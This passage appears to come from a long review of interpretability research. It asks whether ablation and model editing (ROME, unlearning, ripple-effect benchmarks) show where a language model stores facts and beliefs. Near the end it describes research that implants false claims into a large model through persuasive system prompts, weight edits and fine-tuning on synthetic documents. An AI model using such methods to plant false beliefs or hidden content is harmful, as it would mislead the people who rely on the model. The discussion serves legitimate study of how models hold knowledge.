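One of these claims can be true when another is false. The unembedding matrix is necessary for "French" but not specific to it, since it is just as necessary for every other word. The whole network is sufficient for "French" but not specific to it either. A backup route that runs only when another has failed could also be sufficient, even if the model never normally uses it. Yao and colleagues mainly tested their knowledge circuits by running each one with the rest of the network disabled, which tests sufficiency but not the other three claims. The claim about normal use matters most for the argument, because a belief is supposed to explain what a model does with ordinary prompts, rather than what it would do when parts of it are disabled.

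### Two routes to one answer

Suppose that a model has two separate routes from "France" to "French", and that either one is enough. With invented numbers, ablating the routes in every combination might give these results:

| Route A | Route B | Probability of "French" |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 0.60 |
| Ablated | Intact | 0.60 |
| Intact | Ablated | 0.60 |
| Ablated | Ablated | 0.02 |

Ablating both routes removes the answer, but ablating either one alone changes nothing. A researcher who tried only single ablations would therefore wrongly conclude that neither route matters.

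An edge-by-edge search like ACDC would reach a different wrong conclusion. If it ablates route A first, the log probability of "French" doesn't change, so route A scores 0 and the algorithm removes it permanently. Ablating route B then lowers the probability from 0.60 to 0.02, a score of about 3.4, so the algorithm keeps route B. The finished circuit, which contains only route B, reproduces the model's answer perfectly when run alone, but removing it from the full model has no effect because route A is still there. If the algorithm had started with route B, it would have reported route A instead.

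*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls this arrangement an OR gate. It also describes AND gates, where the answer needs both inputs, and ADDER gates, where the contributions add up. According to its proofs, a search that ablates parts of a normal run can find every edge of an AND or ADDER gate, but not every edge of an OR gate. A search that restores clean values to a corrupted run can find every edge of an OR or ADDER gate, but not every edge of an AND gate. In the example, restoring either route would bring back "French", so this second search would find both. The smallest circuit that is as faithful as possible includes only one edge from each OR gate, so researchers looking for small, faithful circuits will tend to leave out the alternatives.

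In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) points out that most causal methods in interpretability count something as a cause only if the outcome would have been different without it. If two causes are both present and each is enough for the outcome, neither passes this test. Mueller adds that one component's output can depend on a second component, and the second on a third, without the first depending on the third. So even if every edge in a chain passes the test, the chain may not be a working path from "France" to "French".

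The example also leaves out which route the model normally uses. The four probabilities would be the same whether both routes run every time or route B stays inactive unless route A fails. To tell the difference, researchers have to look at what route B does while route A is working.

### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues disabled the main heads in the indirect-object circuit, backup heads took over. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in the recall of facts. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played.

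One study compared two measures of each layer's importance to the model's top answer. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the answer's score, calculated by multiplying the layer's output by the unembedding matrix. The total effect is how far the score falls when the layer is ablated and later layers can respond. The study ablated each layer by substituting its outputs from 15 other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since ablating a layer also deprives later layers of its output.

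The later layers were compensating. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. Late MLPs often lower the score of the leading answer in the undamaged model, and they lowered it less when an attention layer that supported the answer was missing. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these two responses restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. So if a layer added 2 to the score of "baseball", ablating it might lower the score by only 0.6. Google DeepMind had trained this model without dropout, so dropout, which Wang and colleagues suspected was the cause of backups, can't be the general explanation.

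Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether a network also compensates for the loss of a single attention head, and whether it does so on ordinary text. They ablated each head of Pythia-1B in turn over a million tokens of the kind of text it was trained on, and ran similar tests on other models, including GPT-2 and Llama. They measured compensation as

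$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Self-repair is Δlogit − ΔDE, where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's score when a head is removed, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, though it was usually incomplete and varied greatly across tokens. On some tokens the rest of the network overcompensated, so removing the head raised the correct token's score.

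Some of this repair comes from layer normalisation rather than a backup. Before calculating the final scores, the network divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so this division amplifies whatever is left, including other components' support for the right answer. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

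Cancellation explains some of the rest. Suppose that a head adds 1 to the score of "French", and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. That was the head's net contribution all along, so no other component has taken over its function. Rushing and Nanda found that in more than 40 per cent of the cases they examined in Llama-7B, a single neuron offset at least a tenth of one head's direct effect. The neurons responsible tended to differ between prompts.

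Cancellation also seems to be common in undamaged models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to partly reverse the contribution of the layer before it. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring contributions was about −0.2, where −1 means opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed in response. They didn't find the pattern in GPT-2, so findings about how GPT-2's layers build up "French" may not carry over to newer models.

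These results show that it is hard to tell from either measure alone whether a model normally uses a component. Ablation can make a component look unimportant because something else takes over when it is missing. The direct effect can make a component look important even though later layers cancel most of what it adds. Rushing and Nanda point out that finding a circuit only requires separating important components from unimportant ones, and that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so partial repair will rarely hide one of them. Their argument is reasonable for ordinary text, but repair can be nearly complete on a narrow set of prompts, as it was for the name movers in the indirect-object circuit. Prompts about countries' official languages are just as narrow.

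### What researchers put in a component's place

The results of an ablation also depend on what replaces the original activation. Setting a head's output to zero can remove a constant that later layers rely on and produce combinations of activations that the network wasn't trained on. A wrong answer could therefore come from those unusual activations rather than from the loss of information about France.

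Layer normalisation makes ablation results harder to interpret. Rushing and Nanda examined one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it mattered most. Setting the head's output to zero made the normalisation step amplify the rest of the residual stream on all of these tokens, compared with 98.75 per cent for mean ablation and 90.66 per cent for resample ablation. Zeroing another head, which supported the right answer, sometimes raised that answer's score.

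Mean and resample ablation disturb the network less, but they can still produce abnormal states. The average of the vectors for many countries may not resemble the vector for any of them. Replacing one head's output with its output on a prompt about Japan leaves that head carrying information about Japan while the others carry information about France. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) instead use the constant that harms the model's predictions least on average, so the measured damage is less likely to come from a badly chosen replacement. They report that the method finds smaller circuits that also predict better, and apply it to locating factual recall.

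In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) measured how much these choices matter. They list six choices in an ablation experiment, including the replacement value, whether to ablate whole components or single connections, and whether to treat token positions separately. Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination. Wang and colleagues' combination gave the indirect-object circuit a faithfulness score of 87 per cent. With other combinations, the same circuit could score above 100 per cent, meaning it rated the right name further above the wrong one than the full model did, or below zero, meaning it rated the wrong name higher.

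Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score considerably, while ablating every token position lowered it. Ablating specific connections at specific positions, the combination closest to Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit, gave a median score well above 100 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave much higher scores than averaging first and then calculating one percentage. Scores for individual prompts also varied widely under a single method, so a good average can include prompts on which the circuit greatly overshoots and others on which it fails.

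Miller and colleagues also tested the circuit that Nanda and colleagues had found for recalling an athlete's sport in Pythia-2.8b. It did far better with mean ablation than with resample ablation, which reduced its accuracy to zero, below the one-third expected from guessing among the three sports. Accuracy fell below chance because the replacement values always came from an athlete who played a different sport, and so pointed to a wrong answer. The same circuit can therefore look adequate or useless depending on the replacement values. This doesn't refute Nanda and colleagues, who were trying to find where the look-up happens, not to isolate a complete circuit.

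Miller and colleagues also explain why ACDC recovered the known circuits of two tiny transformers when it replaced values with zeros but not when it used values from corrupted prompts. In one transformer, a connection carries only the tokens' positions, which are the same in the original and corrupted prompts. Swapping in the corrupted prompt's value therefore changes nothing, and the connection seems unnecessary, whereas setting the value to zero destroys the position information. The circuit found with zeros includes working out the positions and the other takes them as given, so neither is a mistake. Miller and colleagues found that ACDC and two other algorithms recovered the circuits perfectly when each was compared with the right standard for its kind of ablation.

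The same applies to "French". Under zero ablation, the circuit has to include whatever makes the model name a language at all. If activations are instead replaced with their averages over many countries, the circuit needs only what distinguishes France's language from the others, which is closer to a belief about France. Yao and colleagues used zero ablation, which may be one reason their circuits contain so much that serves the whole relation.

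The replacement value may matter less in tests of necessity. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared zero and mean ablation across 30 combinations of model and task. Circuits found with EAP-IG, an automatic method, scored 0.56 on its measure of necessity with zeros and 0.59 with means. Circuits found with another method, RelP, scored 0.11 and 0.14, so the search method mattered much more than the replacement value. One possible reason these results differ from Miller and colleagues' is that a necessity test replaces only the circuit, while a faithfulness test replaces nearly everything outside it.

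### Formal tests of published circuits

A score of 87 per cent doesn't show how good a circuit should be, or how well an arbitrary part of the network would have done. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turned the usual claims about circuits into statistical tests, three of which describe an ideal circuit.

The equivalence test runs the circuit and the full model on the same examples and counts how often each does better. An equivalent circuit should do better about half the time, and Shi and colleagues allowed anything between 40 and 60 per cent. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining network's score still varies with the full model's score across examples. If it does, the remaining network still contains some information relevant to the task. The minimality test looks for unnecessary edges by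 comparing the effect of removing each edge with that of removing randomly added edges.

The tests covered two circuits that programmers wrote into tiny transformers and four that researchers discovered in trained ones. Among the discovered circuits, the induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function, and the greater-than circuit gives a plausible year for the end of a war.

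| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hard-coded circuits | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Induction | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Docstring | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Indirect object | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Greater-than | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The two circuits from GPT-2 Small, greater-than and indirect-object, failed every test. The induction and docstring circuits, which come from toy transformers, did better. Removing about half of the greater-than circuit's edges, or about a fifth of the indirect-object circuit's, had little effect on faithfulness. Every head in the indirect-object circuit had passed Wang and colleagues' own minimality test, but that test didn't cover individual edges.

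The discovered circuits did much better in comparisons with random ones. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random subnetworks containing 90 per cent of the model's edges. Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing the same number of random edges from the rest of the network. So the circuits matter a great deal for these tasks, even though they aren't the whole mechanism.

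Ablating the indirect-object or greater-than circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model when the replacement values came from other prompts, but not when they were zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge it by. A circuit passes their equivalence and independence tests when the tests detect no difference. The researchers didn't measure how often the tests miss real differences, so a pass is weaker evidence than a failure. None of the six circuits recalls a stored fact, and none of the studies discussed here has applied these tests to knowledge circuits.

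### Lesions and double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have long tried to work out what parts of the brain do from the effects of injuries, or lesions. Suppose a patient with damage in one region can no longer recognise faces but can still read. This single dissociation is weak evidence that the region is specific to faces, because recognising faces might be harder than reading and so suffer first from any damage. The evidence is much better if a second patient, with damage somewhere else, can recognise faces but can't read, because a difference in difficulty can't explain both cases. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber named this pattern a double dissociation in 1955.

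*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) looked for a double dissociation between recall and reasoning in language models. It identified one set of components for recalling facts and another for reasoning, then disabled each set and tested both abilities, using linguistic puzzles to test reasoning.

| Components disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
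| Recall components | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning components | −3% | −14% |
| Random components, same number | −2% | −2% |

The results fit the expected pattern, and the random control makes it unlikely that any damage of this size would have produced it. But recall fell by only 15 per cent, so most of it survived without the components supposedly responsible. The dissociation is also between two broad abilities, while the second premise of the argument is about single facts. A set of components that helps with facts in general is not a belief about France, any more than a memory region in the brain is.

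Other studies found less specificity. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, EAP-IG circuits were fairly necessary for their own tasks but about equally important for others. When a circuit was removed, the accuracy lost on its own task and on other tasks differed by an average of only 0.7 points if its activations were replaced with zeros, and 1.6 points if they were replaced with averages. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that specificity can also depend on the model. In the Gemma-3 family, ablating the components that models use to judge text damaged factual recall more than ablating random components of the same number and type, but this wasn't true of the other models tested.

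The right test of the second premise would use two facts with the same relation. Removing the circuit for France's language should take away "French" and leave "Japanese", and removing the circuit for Japan's should do the reverse. A circuit that serves the whole relation, like Yao and colleagues' language circuit, can't pass this test. Yona and colleagues' entity neurons come closer, since suppressing the Obama neuron barely affected facts about Trump. But that would only separate one person's facts from another's, and the facts about each person would still be lost or kept together.

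Even a double dissociation wouldn't reveal what the parts do. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) retells an earlier thought experiment in which a biologist tries to understand a radio by removing one transistor from each of a hundred radios. If the radios buzz, the biologist concludes that the transistor is necessary for normal sound. This is true, but it doesn't explain how a radio works, whereas an engineer who traced the circuit diagram could build another radio.

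In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied popular neuroscience methods, including lesions, to a classic microprocessor. Engineers already understand such a chip at every level, so the researchers could check whether the methods led to a correct account of it. Lesions could mislead here. If disabling one transistor stopped a chess program but not a word processor, someone might call it a chess transistor, even though it might only help to add numbers in a way that the chess program happens to need.

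One reply is that neural networks allow much better experiments than brains do. As McGrath and colleagues point out, researchers know every parameter of a network, can read all of its activations at once, and can run long series of interventions quickly. Researchers can also undo an ablation and repeat it on a thousand different questions, which is impossible with a lesion in a patient. These advantages remove many of the practical problems of lesion studies and make the remedies for redundancy possible, such as ablating two routes together or restoring one at a time.

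But experiments on a microprocessor can also be exact and repeatable, and that doesn't prevent the mistake about the chess transistor. The mistake comes from not knowing which unit to study or what it computes. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that networks have this problem too, because their parameters have no obvious meaning and nobody is sure how to group them. The best answer so far is to predict a specific change and test it. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped a model's Texas features for California ones, it answered "Sacramento", which showed what those features contribute in a way that damaging them alone couldn't have.

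### Lost answers and lost information

Even if all these problems are solved and ablating a circuit reliably stops the model from answering "French", the information might still be in the network. The circuit may have carried the fact to the output while the model stored it elsewhere.

Research on machine unlearning, which aims to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, shows that this happens. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning has removed that date, then the weights it leaves behind should be no different, apart from random variation, from the weights it would have left if the date had been 1949. In terms of probability, the weights θ after unlearning *U* must contain no information about the answer *Y*:

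$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

*I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A model can fail this test even if it never gives the right date.

Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B, by checking whether they could recover the facts without teaching them to the model again. For facts from the model's original training, such as the years of major events, they recovered at least 88 per cent of the accuracy of a comparable model that had not undergone unlearning, so most of the information had apparently been hidden rather than removed. For made-up birthdays that they had taught the model in additional training, the figure was under 35 per cent for two of the methods but still high for the third. Removal therefore seems possible for some facts, but Deeb and Roger warn that tests on recently taught facts can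 make unlearning look more thorough than it is.

Some later methods intervene only while the model is running and leave its weights unchanged. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, notes that these methods may suppress an output while leaving the underlying representation intact. An ablation also leaves at least the weights outside the circuit unchanged, so it may do the same.

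People can lose the ability to give an answer without losing the belief behind it. After a stroke, someone may be unable to say "French" but still choose the French phrasebook before a trip to Paris. The missing word would not show that the person had stopped believing that the French speak French. If ablating a circuit removes the word "French" from a model's answers to one kind of prompt, researchers would still need to test whether the model picks French from a list, translates a sign in Paris correctly, and answers questions that depend on knowing the language. If the model passes these tests, the circuit was necessary for saying the word on that kind of prompt, and whatever the model believes about France must be somewhere else.

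## What rewriting a stored fact proves

Ablation can only remove an answer, but in model editing, researchers change selected weights so that the model gives a new answer and keeps giving it. If a change to one matrix makes GPT-2 place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, that matrix may still not have contained the model's belief about where the tower is. The model may have stored the old fact elsewhere, and what the edit adds may be too narrow to count as a belief. Showing that the matrix did contain the belief would support the argument's third premise and fit the idea of a belief as something that can change.

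### The ROME edit

Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, to test their conclusion from causal tracing that MLPs in the middle layers supply what a model has memorised about a subject. ROME changes only the second matrix of a single MLP, *W*, which Meng and colleagues treat as a memory. Multiplying *W* by a key (a vector that stands for a subject) gives a value (a vector containing what the layer adds about that subject). Editing the model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome takes three steps.

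1. To get the key, they run the model on 50 short random texts that each end in "Eiffel Tower". They record the vector that enters *W* at the last token of the name, and average the results.
2. To get the value, they search for a vector that makes the model answer "Rome" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. The search also penalises changes to how the model completes "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower stays a tower.
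3. They then change *W* so that the key produces the new value, with as little effect as possible on other keys.

The third step has an exact solution:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Here $\hat{W}$ is the edited matrix, $k_*$ is the key and $v_*$ is the new value, which is the desired output for that key. The difference $v_* - Wk_*$ is how far the old matrix's output is from that value. *C*, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which directions are common among keys in general. The change is "rank-one" because it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row.

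Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, because the denominator of Λ cancels. For any other key *k*, the output moves by a fraction *r* of the same gap:

$$\hat{W}k = Wk + r\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad r = \frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

If *r* is 0.05 for the Louvre, the Louvre gets 5 per cent of the change made for the Eiffel Tower. Using the inverse of *C* gives less weight to directions that many subjects share, which helps keep *r* small for other subjects.

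The key contains the subject but not the relation. In "The Eiffel Tower is in", the model processes the last token of the name before it reaches "is in", so it would compute the same key if the prompt continued with words about the tower's height or architect instead. The edit therefore changes what this layer supplies about the tower for every question, not just questions about its location. This is a problem for the second premise because the unit that ROME rewrites belongs to a subject rather than to a single fact.

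The search in the second step chooses the value because it produces "Rome", so the edit is almost guaranteed to succeed on the edited prompt. The informative results come from other prompts. Meng and colleagues tested 7,500 false statements on GPT-2 XL, along with paraphrases and prompts about neighbouring subjects whose old answer was still right. For example, an edit that moves Paris to another country should leave Marseille in France. The table shows how often the model gave the desired answer a higher probability than the alternative.

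| Method | New answer, edited prompt | New answer, paraphrases | Old answer, neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Fine-tuning, or further training on the new statement, changed the answer but also damaged the model's answers about neighbours. Editing the neurons found by Dai and colleagues' method had little more effect than leaving the model alone. ROME did well on all three measures, with similar results on GPT-J. The effects also appeared in longer texts. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he had worked with a fellow physician and invented the first vaccine. It still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy, as it had before the edit.

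Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at every combination of layer and token. It worked best at the last token of the subject. Generalisation peaked at layer 18, one of the middle layers where causal tracing had found large effects. They took this agreement as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

### Editing a layer where the fact is not stored

The agreement was between averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether it held for individual facts, using 652 that GPT-J completed correctly. Causal tracing located many of these outside layers 4 to 9, where edits are usually made, including some in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. If editing works by replacing what a layer stores, an edit at layer 6 should work better for facts that tracing places there than for facts it places elsewhere.

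For each fact, Hase and colleagues measured how much of the lost probability came back when they restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers. They then edited the fact separately at each of nine layers, from the first to the last, and scored the edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

$$\text{Rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

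An edit that raises the new answer from 0.02 to 0.51 scores 0.5, and one that raises it to 1 scores 1.

At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing result and the rewrite score was −0.13, so edits worked slightly less well on the facts that tracing located there. At most layers, the correlation was close to zero. Layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in ROME's scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

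The correlation is so weak partly because ROME nearly always works. Its average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. Even so, an edit that works at almost any layer can't show where the fact was stored. Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success, including paraphrases and neighbouring subjects, and with a second model and a second dataset.

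They then looked for a kind of edit whose success tracing might predict better. They tried erasing the fact, strengthening it, and changing the answer to whatever the model produced when noise disrupted the subject. Tracing was of little use for any of these. It helped slightly more in a task they call Fact Forcing, which copies the conditions of causal tracing. They added noise to the subject and edited the model to give the true answer anyway. When they made this edit by fine-tuning, the tracing results explained about 3 per cent more of the variation than the choice of layer alone, compared with 1.5 per cent in the other experiments. The relationship was statistically significant, but always editing an early or middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

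Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model accumulates across many others. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They don't conclude that causal tracing is wrong. It may correctly show where activations carry information about a fact, which is a different question from where changing the weights will alter the answer. Tracing helped Meng and colleagues identify the last subject token as the best place to edit. Hase and colleagues tested only short English prompts on models of up to 6 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger ones.

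### Successful edits at random places

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, posed the problem more generally, using truthfulness instead of a stored fact. They started from an earlier method that uses probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, to find attention heads that distinguish true answers from false ones. The method selects 16 of the 1,024 heads in Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and shifts their outputs in the direction typical of true answers. This improved the model's answers much more than shifting 16 random heads the same way, which seemed to show that truthfulness was located in the selected heads.

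Wang and Veitch suspected that the comparison was unfair, because the method used the same activations to choose the heads and to design the shift. A random head might work just as well with a shift suited to it. So for each set of heads, they used pairs of truthful and untruthful answers to train the best possible adjustment to those heads alone. Adjusting the 16 selected heads worked about as well as training the whole model to be truthful, but adjusting random heads often worked just as well.

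Sixteen heads might be enough to produce almost any behaviour, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 24 randomly chosen heads, one at a time. Five of them each worked as well as training the whole model, and the probes hadn't rated any of the five highly. If the researchers had tested only the selected heads, the evidence that those heads contained truthfulness would have looked about as strong as such evidence can be.

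Truthfulness is a broad tendency, and many parts of a network may be able to influence it. A fact edit has to change one answer and leave similar ones alone, so it could be harder to make in the wrong place. Wang and Veitch's experiment doesn't settle whether it is, but it shows that an editing study should compare its edit with the best available edit elsewhere in the network. Meng and colleagues made part of this comparison for facts. Their edits at other tokens generalised poorly or damaged other answers, which is evidence that the subject's last token is special, but there is much less evidence that a particular layer is.

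### Overriding a fact without replacing it

Defenders of localisation can accept all these results. They can plausibly reply that if an edit can override a fact without touching the place where the model stores it, the fact may still be where tracing suggests. But they then have to give up their original argument, because if a successful edit can be an override, its success is not evidence that the edited part contained the old fact.

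Another possible reply is that the model stores the fact in several places and the edit changes one of them. In that case, the other copies should still support "Paris" and the new value has to outweigh them, so the edit is still an override. Either explanation would account for Niu and colleagues' example, in which GPT-2 XL still linked Ottawa to Canada after the edit. Researchers could look for surviving copies by checking whether the unedited layers still raise the old answer's score when the model gives the new one.

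Editing does support the weaker claim that the end of Pierre Curie's name is a good place to supply a fact about him to the rest of the network, whatever the model stored there before. When ROME writes a new value there, later layers can use it in more than one way, even in sentences that the search never included, such as the one about the vaccine.

### The consequences of an edit

If an edit changes what a model believes, its answers to questions that depend on that belief should change too. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) calls these changes ripple effects and introduces a benchmark, RippleEdits, to measure them. In one example, the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The table shows ROME's average accuracy on GPT-2 XL for four of the benchmark's six tests.

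| Test | What should be true after the edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Prince is also Nicholas's sibling | 26.5% |
| Combining the edit with facts about the new object | Nicholas's profession is among the professions of Prince's siblings | 37.9% |
| Reaching the edit through another subject | The founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, has Nicholas as a sibling | 37.7% |
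| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before | 37.6% |

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked on the original prompt, and only questions for which the unedited model had the relevant knowledge, so failed edits and missing facts about Prince's family don't explain these scores. Average accuracy over all six tests was between 38 and 66 per cent across the models and three weight-editing methods they tested. But the edits carried over to other names for the same subject, such as "Prince Roger Nelson", at least 86.8 per cent of the time.

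The damage in the last row of the table is what one would expect from an edit whose key contains only the subject. Meng and colleagues' neighbour test couldn't detect it, because the test covered other subjects and not other facts about the same subject.

In a sample of 200 failures by GPT-2 XL after ROME edits, the model gave the old answer in only 27 per cent of cases. It avoided answering, with words like "unknown", in 31 per cent, and gave a wrong name or unrelated text in 42 per cent. Someone who had changed their mind about one fact but missed a consequence would probably keep giving the old answer, so many of these failures look more like damage than like an outdated belief. Facts about popular subjects were especially hard to update. On GPT-J, ROME's accuracy on logical generalisation was 53.8 per cent for random subjects and 5.5 per cent for popular ones, which tend to have many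 more related facts.

Cohen and colleagues got their best results by putting the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that", without changing any weights. On average, this beat ROME by 29 points on LLaMA and by more than 10 on GPT-NeoX. The result makes the tests harder to interpret as tests of belief, because a person can work out what would follow if Prince had another sibling without believing that he has one. Failing the tests is evidence that a model doesn't believe the new fact, but a model could pass them by only supposing that the fact is true.

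*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* repeated the tests in 2026 with 100 edits about popular subjects. The diffusion models scored within or above the range of two ordinary models, LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5. But the scores again covered only successful edits, which numbered from 18 to 99 depending on the model and method. The paper warns against comparing scores from such different sets of edits.

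### Edits that work in one direction

Meng and colleagues note that ROME edits work in only one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. This is because the model computes the key for the Space Needle when it processes that name. A prompt asking for Seattle's landmark doesn't contain the name, so the model doesn't compute the key needed to retrieve the new value from the edited matrix.

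This resembles the reversal curse, but a model with the reversal curse lacks an answer in one direction. An edited model may instead give the new answer in one direction and the old answer in the other. For example, it can say that the Space Needle is in Paris and still name it when asked for a landmark in Seattle. Two separate associations explain this better than a single belief does.

One-way recall doesn't rule out belief, because people have it too. A language learner may understand a foreign word on the page but be unable to produce it when speaking, yet would still accept the translation if someone suggested it. A fairer test would therefore ask the model whether a statement naming both the Space Needle and Seattle is true, with the names in each order. If the answers still conflicted, failed recall would be a hard explanation to defend.

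### Editing as belief revision

Philosophers have studied for decades how a rational person should revise their beliefs when they learn something new. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that model editing faces the same problem without a clear standard for solving it. In one classical theory, a person who learns something that contradicts their beliefs should give up those with the least explanatory power. In Bayesian theories, beliefs come in degrees, and new evidence makes each related claim more or less probable.

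On either approach, the right response depends on what else the person believes and where the information comes from. Someone who heard that the Space Needle was in London might ask whether the speaker was reliable, or whether anyone had moved it, but an edit provides only a prompt and a new answer. Sometimes several responses are equally reasonable. If Obama and the Canadian politician Justin Trudeau were compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, so a benchmark that accepted only one of these answers would measure agreement with its designers.

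To get a clear standard for judging edits, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They added rules that made some facts evidence for others. For example, studying at a school of architecture made someone more likely to be an architect. They trained a language model from scratch on sentences about this world and fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences. After each edit, they could compare the language model's probabilities with the exact probabilities a Bayesian reasoner would reach. The edits generalised poorly, and the language model's probabilities consistently diverged from the Bayesian ones.

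Hase and colleagues point out that when an edit fails to spread, the editing method may be at fault, the model may be unable to keep its beliefs consistent, or the model may be imitating the people who wrote its training text and have no single set of beliefs to edit. They also doubt that an edit uses any ability the model has to revise beliefs, because a few training steps towards one new answer look much like ordinary next-word training, which never required the model to work out what new information implied.

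Someone who thinks the model's stored facts are beliefs has a good reply. If a surgeon changed one of a person's beliefs overnight, the person's other beliefs might stay the same for some time, and nobody would conclude that the original state had not been a belief. But the person would use the new belief to answer questions that depended on it. If they now believed that Nicholas was Prince's sibling, and were asked about the professions of Prince's siblings, they would think of Nicholas and then of his profession. The reply therefore explains ROME's low score on that kind of question less well than it explains ROME's failure to update facts that the model may store separately. However, small models often answer two-step questions by a shortcut, so GPT-2 may not have used the original fact in this way either, in which case the fact was no more like a belief before the edit than after it.

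An edit can also change the wrong measure of a model's confidence. A model might express 80 per cent confidence in the title of Beyoncé's latest album by giving that title a probability of 0.8, or by writing that it is 80 per cent sure. Raising the probability doesn't necessarily change the confidence the model states in writing, and Hase and colleagues don't think anyone knows which of the two reflects its degree of belief.

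### How deeply models hold implanted facts

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared editing with two other ways of making a model accept something false. Their 24 false claims ranged from plausible recent events to obvious errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. They ran most of their tests on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which is far larger than the models Cohen and colleagues edited, which had at most 20 billion parameters.

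They implanted each claim in three ways. The first was a persuasive system prompt, which is a set of instructions the model reads before a conversation. The second was AlphaEdit, a newer method that, like ROME, edits selected weights. The third was synthetic document fine-tuning, which meant training the model on 40,000 generated articles, textbook passages and other texts written as if the claim were true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They then tested what they call belief depth, which has three parts.

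**Generality** is whether the model uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it. If a model believes that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, this should affect the code it writes for a smart oven and its estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompting and synthetic documents both did well, except on the most absurd claims. AlphaEdit did badly, and often implanted one aspect of a claim without the rest. The comparison put AlphaEdit at some disadvantage, because Slocum and colleagues had to break detailed stories into single-sentence edits to use it.

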